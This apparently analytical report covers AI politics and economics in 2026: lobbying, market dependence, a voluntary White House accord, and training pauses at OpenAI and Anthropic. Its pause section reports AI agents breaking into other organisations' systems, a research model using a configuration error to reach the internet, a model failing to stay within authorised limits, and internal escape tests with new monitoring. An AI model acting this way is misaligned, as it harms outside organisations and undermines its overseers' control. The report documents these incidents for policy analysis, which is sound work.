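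The concern is bipartisan. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* quotes similar warnings about a few companies' power from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren. The AI groups also noticed the public mood. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, reports The Intercept's finding that the two largest networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races and most of the rest into primaries, where fewer people vote and money has more influence.

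The elections are good evidence that the AI industry cannot simply buy the results it wants, but weaker evidence that strict rules will follow. Polls suggest that voters do not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes, and Democrats had other advantages this year. A city that refuses a data centre may protect its residents from higher electricity bills without affecting how a developer tests its models, since the developer can build somewhere else. A new federal law would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

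### When growth depends on AI

A government may hesitate to restrain AI even if nobody lobbies it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that AI companies' shares accounted for nearly three quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026, up to late October. Many people's pensions follow the index, and spending on data centres supports jobs and economic growth.

High capital requirements make the costs of a strict rule much easier to see than its benefits. Suppose a government made developers wait six months before releasing their next models. Investors would expect less revenue, and share prices could fall the same day. If the delay prevented a disaster, nobody would know for certain. An elected official would be blamed for any fall in share prices and might get no credit for preventing the disaster.

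Public money can deepen this dependence. Marciniak points out that state guarantees, pension investments, tax breaks and spending by regulated utilities can leave households with the losses from an investment boom while investors keep most of the gains. If investors also expect a government rescue, they will lend at lower interest rates, and the industry will grow larger than it otherwise would. On 29 October progressive members of the House introduced a resolution against any bailout of AI companies. No company had asked for a bailout, but the resolution might make investors more careful.

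The US government says it will not slow AI down. In late September the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and CBS News reported him saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Gold notes that his administration also favours a single federal framework over state laws.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor could still find problems that a company would rather hide. A company that refused to fix them would not risk a fine, but it would risk its reputation and its relations with the White House.

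Economic dependence is only one possible explanation for this approach. Supporters of light regulation also cite competition with China, and a president who dislikes regulation might take the same view even if AI were a small industry. The administration has intervened at least once, when it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

Dependence can also be a reason to regulate. Governments supervise banks closely because so much of the economy would suffer if banks failed. But many banking rules came after a financial crisis had made that damage clear. A government that waits for a similar crisis involving AI before it regulates may act too late.

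### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

These pressures are not overwhelming, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 after their AI agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The start of pre-training for a new frontier model | More than a month |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some tasks |
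| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | No end date given on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data, to better protect the model from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company's other pauses. By the end of August, it had restarted most reinforcement learning with a new system for detecting bad behaviour, while some high-risk tasks were still awaiting staff review.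 Anthropic had also moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security and related work since April, prioritising this work over research where necessary, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*.

OpenAI's August pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be unusually dangerous if hackers used it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. New monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, and OpenAI will have to keep paying for it after the pause. In September, OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes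 Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its systems, and fixed the weaknesses they found before it resumed training.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. This is the best evidence that a developer will give up revenue for safety. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and a month later Mowshowitz was expecting version 6.2.

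Neither company has published the full cost of its pauses. If OpenAI spends $25 billion on compute for research and development in 2026, two weeks of that compute costs about $1 billion. The August pause covered only part of that work, and OpenAI could use some of the idle chips for other tasks, so the pause probably wasted much less than that. Both companies kept selling their existing models.

Both companies also had ordinary business reasons to stop. An agent that breaks into another organisation's computers can bring lawsuits and drive customers away, and a stolen model would help competitors. The pauses therefore show that a developer will interrupt training to fix a security failure that has already occurred or to prevent a theft it can easily imagine. They provide little evidence of what it would do if its researchers warned of a danger that had not yet harmed anyone, and rivals disagreed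 with the warning.

Outsiders can only partly check whether the pauses solved the problems. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood found weaknesses affecting OpenAI's production safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed all of these, but neither group had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The two companies did not coordinate the pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI stopped training in September. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's haste. OpenAI could tolerate falling 11 days behind, but a longer pause would have given its rivals time to release several models.

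Amodei wants the industry to gain an extra year or two, while OpenAI's September pause lasted about 11 days. If Anthropic alone stopped training for a year and its revenue did not grow, it could pay its bills from its cash, but its compute payments would then rise while rivals sold newer models.
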